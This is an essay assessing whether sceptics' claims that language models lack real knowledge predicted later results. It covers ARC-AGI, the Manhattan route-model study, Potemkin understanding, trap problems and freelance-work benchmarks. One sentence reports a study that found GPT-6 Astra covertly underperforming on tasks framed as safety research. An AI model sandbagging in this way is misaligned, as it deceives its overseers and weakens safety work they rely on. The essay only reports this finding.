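A model could fail all of these tests and still know when QR codes were invented. Three-year-olds usually fail tests of whether they understand that other people can have false beliefs, but nobody doubts that they know where their shoes are. The failures matter more in a job such as taking notes for a doctor, where "the patient believes she is allergic to penicillin" and "the patient is allergic to penicillin" may call for different treatment.

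## Whether denying that models know has predicted what they can do

Nadia, the sceptic in the chemistry example, expected a model to fail on new reactions, planted mistakes and reworded questions. Real sceptics have made similar predictions since at least 2020, and we can compare many of those predictions with what later models did. If most came true, a forecaster should pay attention when someone says that models don't really know things, whatever "know" means.

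### What should happen if models don't know

The sceptical hypothesis is that a system which only matches patterns will do well on problems that resemble its training text. It should do badly on new problems, on familiar problems with an important detail changed, and on long tasks. For altered problems, we can measure

G = P(fails the altered problem | solves the original)

If a model solves 80 problems and then fails 20 of them after someone changes a detail that matters, G is 0.25. A system that had only learned what the answers usually look like should have a high G, even if it did very well on the originals. People also fail some of the changed problems, so ideally we would compare the model with people who can solve the originals.

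Failing a long task is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than it seems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that systems unable to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs won't "solve physics". In this puzzle you move a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one, and eight discs take 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. Someone who understands the puzzle but has a 1% chance of slipping on each move has only about an 8% chance of making all 255 correctly. Unlike someone who doesn't understand it, though, she will probably notice a slip and correct it.

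### Predictions that failed

Bender and Koller made an unusually clear prediction in an appendix to their 2020 paper. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations, which included the answers seven, six, ten and five, but never eight. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any language model trained only on text. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced the same year, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. It also learned only from text, so it contradicts the prediction despite Bender and Koller's exemption for models trained on richer data.

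They had also asked GPT-2 how to fend off a bear with some sticks, the question their octopus couldn't answer. One continuation advised punching the bear and running to the store. Current chatbots give much better advice, but they have been post-trained and many have learned from images, so their success isn't a clean test of what a model can learn from text alone.

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. For example, it gave five as the total of two trophies plus one more. In 2022 Scott Alexander, who wrote the parable about water, tried nine of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the newer version got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. It also scored four and a half out of six on prompts that Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had used against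 the original GPT-3. In one of these, someone adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had continued the story with the drinker's death.

Alexander's scores probably overstate the progress. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus reports Davis's objection that Alexander retested only the prompts the old model had failed, so he couldn't have noticed if the new one did worse on others. When Davis compared the two versions on the full set, he found a smaller improvement, and the new version did worse on some prompts.

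The original tests were biased the other way. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis report 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. But they designed the prompts to be hard, and first discarded any that a game based on GPT-3 handled well. They call the totals "essentially meaningless". So neither side measured GPT-3's overall failure rate, though Alexander showed that many of the particular failures were temporary.

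### Predictions that held

In 2022, Marcus offered another bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. He would very likely have won, since GPT-4, which came out in 2023, usually failed Yildirim and Paul's question about balancing a cube and a sphere. But the bet was easy to win because it didn't specify how often GPT-4 had to fail. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that people's models of the world are messy too.

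François Chollet made a riskier prediction, that training on more text would not be enough for models to solve ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles he released in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones doesn't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that AI systems didn't do well on the test until 2024. Base models that answer without reasoning first still did badly on it in March 2026.

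The models that made major progress on the puzzles, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, were language models trained to reason at length before answering. Chollet's prediction was useful because he identified a missing ability and what would not supply it. But anyone who took it to mean that systems built on language models would never solve the puzzles was proved wrong within about five years.

### Claims that predicted nothing

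Marcus also wrote that there had been "zero qualitative change" between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that the newer models still lacked genuine comprehension. He didn't say what a qualitative change would look like, so it's hard to think of a result that would have counted against him. Similarly, his remark about the Tower of Hanoi covers only systems that can't solve the puzzle, so a system that solved it and then made great discoveries in physics wouldn't contradict it.

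Claims like these can still be true. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the chatbot ELIZA, whose makers could have fixed each silly reply that critics pointed out, and the critics would still have been right that it had no real intelligence. The claim about comprehension may be right in the same way, but forecasters can't use it to predict what models will be able to do.

### Detours in Manhattan

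An experiment with taxi routes supports the sceptical hypothesis much better than lists of odd answers do. In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next turn on routes through Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*). Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The networks never saw a map. Given a new start and destination, they produced a valid route at least 96% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes usually found the shortest one.

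Valid turns don't prove that a network has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4, the game in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions, without any record of the board. They therefore used a stricter standard. A network has recovered the map only if, for every route *s* that leads to a place *q*,

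continuations the network allows after *s* = continuations the streets allow from *q*

Two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination should leave the same options open. The table shows how well each network's output matched this rule, with 1 as a perfect score. It also shows how often the networks completed a valid route when the researchers replaced some of their turns with random legal ones.

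| Training routes | Same place, same options | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

As a sceptic would expect, the two networks trained on shortest routes did very well on ordinary trips but were almost useless when one turn in ten was a detour.

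The network trained on random routes is harder for the sceptic to explain. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map its directions implied, some streets ran in impossible directions and others needed flyovers. Yet it reached the destination 97% of the time when half its turns were detours. It had far more training data, but being trained on routes through unusual places seems to matter more than quantity. The network trained on varied shortest routes had about ten times as many examples as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and did no better.

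The same contrast appeared in Othello. A network trained on championship games failed immediately when forced into unusual moves, while one trained on randomly generated games kept playing almost perfectly.

In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa said it was hard to imagine any notion of AGI that didn't involve a good world model. He may be right, but his own experiment suggests that a patchy world model can be good enough for a lot of work. That depends on how much the model gets wrong and whether the work relies on those parts.

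### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A Potemkin village is a row of fine facades with nothing behind them. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use the name for a model that passes the questions we would use to check a person's understanding, but then misapplies the concept. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's verdict on whether *x* is an example of a concept, and *f*\*(*x*) the correct verdict. Let *S* be a set of questions that people get right only if they understand the concept. The model has Potemkin understanding if

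*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that the word didn't rhyme. Exams test people well because people's misunderstandings are few and predictable. If models misunderstand things in other ways, a good exam result is weaker evidence of what they understand.

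Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed about 40% of the time when it had to produce an example or edit one. It also misclassified about 28% of ready-made examples. (The paper prints 0.55 for classification, because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.)

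*S* contained only the definition, which is a weak test even for people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 40% is specific to models. The post's author still doubts that people would do as badly, which seems reasonable for concepts like rhyme.

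The researchers also had models produce an example of a concept and later judge whether it was one. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. Much of this incoherence was already gone in models that existed when the paper came out. In another test, where models wrote new questions about a concept and then graded their own answers, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, so reasoning didn't remove the whole problem.

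Nobody seems to have repeated the full test on newer models, but *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports similar checks on ten models and 491 concepts. When the models judged their own examples, GPT-5.2's score, converted to the 2025 scale, was 0.14 and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.09. On their own non-examples, the scores were 0.31 and 0.26. Both models did worse when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve it. GPT-5.2 did little better than guessing on that task. Kadavath and colleagues' models also had trouble with that option.

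Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared the models' consistency with a list of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for scores on a medical exam. One possible reason is that a model that approves whatever it has written will look consistent and also let its mistakes through. The pattern held only between models; within a single model, consistency about a concept didn't predict mistakes involving that concept. With ten models this is far from conclusive, but it is a warning against using consistency alone as a sign of knowledge.

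### Altered problems in 2026

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) measures something very close to G. It tested nine systems, each a combination of model and settings, on calculations and on "trap" versions in which the usual method no longer applies. The weakest system failed 36% of the traps whose originals it had solved, and the strongest failed 3%.

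The 3% figure is evidence against the general form of the hypothesis, because we would not expect it from a system that only recognises templates. But the remaining errors look like template matching. Several models gave the exact wrong numbers that the researchers had calculated in advance for someone applying the standard method without thinking. On the clearest trap, seven of the nine systems did this, including the strongest. Letting models reason first reduced the failures but did not get them to check whether the method still applied.

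*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) finds something similar at a higher level. Leading models now correctly answer nearly every question on the main physics benchmarks, and some of their few remaining errors apply a correct principle where it doesn't hold. In all four attempts at a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points. The rule describes the fragments at a single moment, but they can land at different times.

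Models also seem poor at catching such errors. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models work out the physics of invented worlds, including one where force equals mass times velocity. In 22 of 30 trials that contained a mistake, the model failed to notice it. The sample is tiny, and it doesn't show how often the models made mistakes.

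### Games, paid work and proofs

ARC-AGI-3 is probably the best test of how models handle something new. It consists of simple video games with no instructions, words or familiar symbols. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few controls, and must discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels and must differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. People can solve all of the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

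ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's standard set-up in September. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Some of the early failure came from the test set-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official version, which discarded its reasoning after every move. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with a set-up that preserves the reasoning. ARC Prize's staff had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could win, but Astra used fewer than the median person on 96% of levels.

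A sceptic can reasonably reply that developers may have trained on very similar games. The ARC-AGI-3 paper suggests that this happened with the two earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' private numbering of colours although nobody had told it the numbering. ARC Prize also says that its games are closed and predictable in a way the world isn't, and it doesn't regard Astra as AGI.

The Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss as a puzzle, because it gives AI agents real freelance projects that someone had paid for. It counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By then, models had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad. Models were doing far better on benchmarks than on paid work, as sceptics said.

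The gap then narrowed quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a success rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for two other recent models. More than half of the projects still fail, so sceptics are right that models can't yet replace most freelancers, but those who inferred in 2025 that models weren't getting any closer were badly wrong.

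Performance can also understate ability. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items presented as safety research and about 16% of matched items presented as capabilities research.

The clearest successes on new problems are in mathematics, because the answer to an open problem can't be in the training text. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means, roughly, that there is no efficient formula for a certain quantity calculated from a table of numbers. That question had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

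Another result counts even more directly against the idea that models repeat what people have written. Many researchers expected that the best possible method for multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers would take about *n*² steps. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that it takes about *n*^2.25. A system that followed the most common opinion in its training text would have favoured *n*².

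The sceptic's best remaining option is to narrow the hypothesis. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well in fields where they have plenty of background knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics has both, so the narrower hypothesis fits the proofs. It also explains why freelance work, where a client's taste matters, lagged behind. But it predicts slow progress wherever feedback is vague, which doesn't fit the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance work in about a year.

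The record suggests that sceptics often predicted correctly where models would fail but usually misjudged how long the failures would last, which is what a forecast mostly depends on.

### Which parts of knowing help a forecaster

Transfer, the ability to handle new and altered problems, helps the most. Nearly every job consists of cases that differ somewhat from earlier ones, and researchers can measure transfer directly over time. A forecaster who had tracked G would have seen it fall as models improved, and would also know that the remaining failures occur mostly where a familiar method stops working.

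Coherence helps predict what a model can do if we measure it on the task we care about. In the Manhattan tests, the networks with the least coherent maps failed at the first detours. But a general consistency score can mislead, as the medical mistakes show, and the network trained on random routes did far better than we would expect from its strange map.

Error detection matters most for long tasks. Suppose a system makes a slip at each step with probability *e*, misses a share *m* of its slips, and corrects the rest. If slips are independent and any uncorrected one ruins the work, its chance of finishing *n* steps successfully is

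P(success) = (1 − *e* × *m*)^*n*

A system that slips on average once every 100 steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if it never detects its slips. The success rate rises to 51% if it misses two-thirds of them, and to 90% if it misses only a tenth. A modest improvement in checking could therefore make a model suddenly useful for work it used to fail at, even if it slips just as often. We have much less evidence on how well models detect their slips than on transfer, and better measurements would help forecasters a lot.

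Once we have figures for all of these, saying that the model does or doesn't "know" its subject wouldn't change the forecast. Doubting that models understood things did give researchers some useful ideas. They looked for detours, traps and misapplied definitions, and found real weaknesses. But this helped forecasters only when the researchers said which problems a model would get wrong and then tested it.
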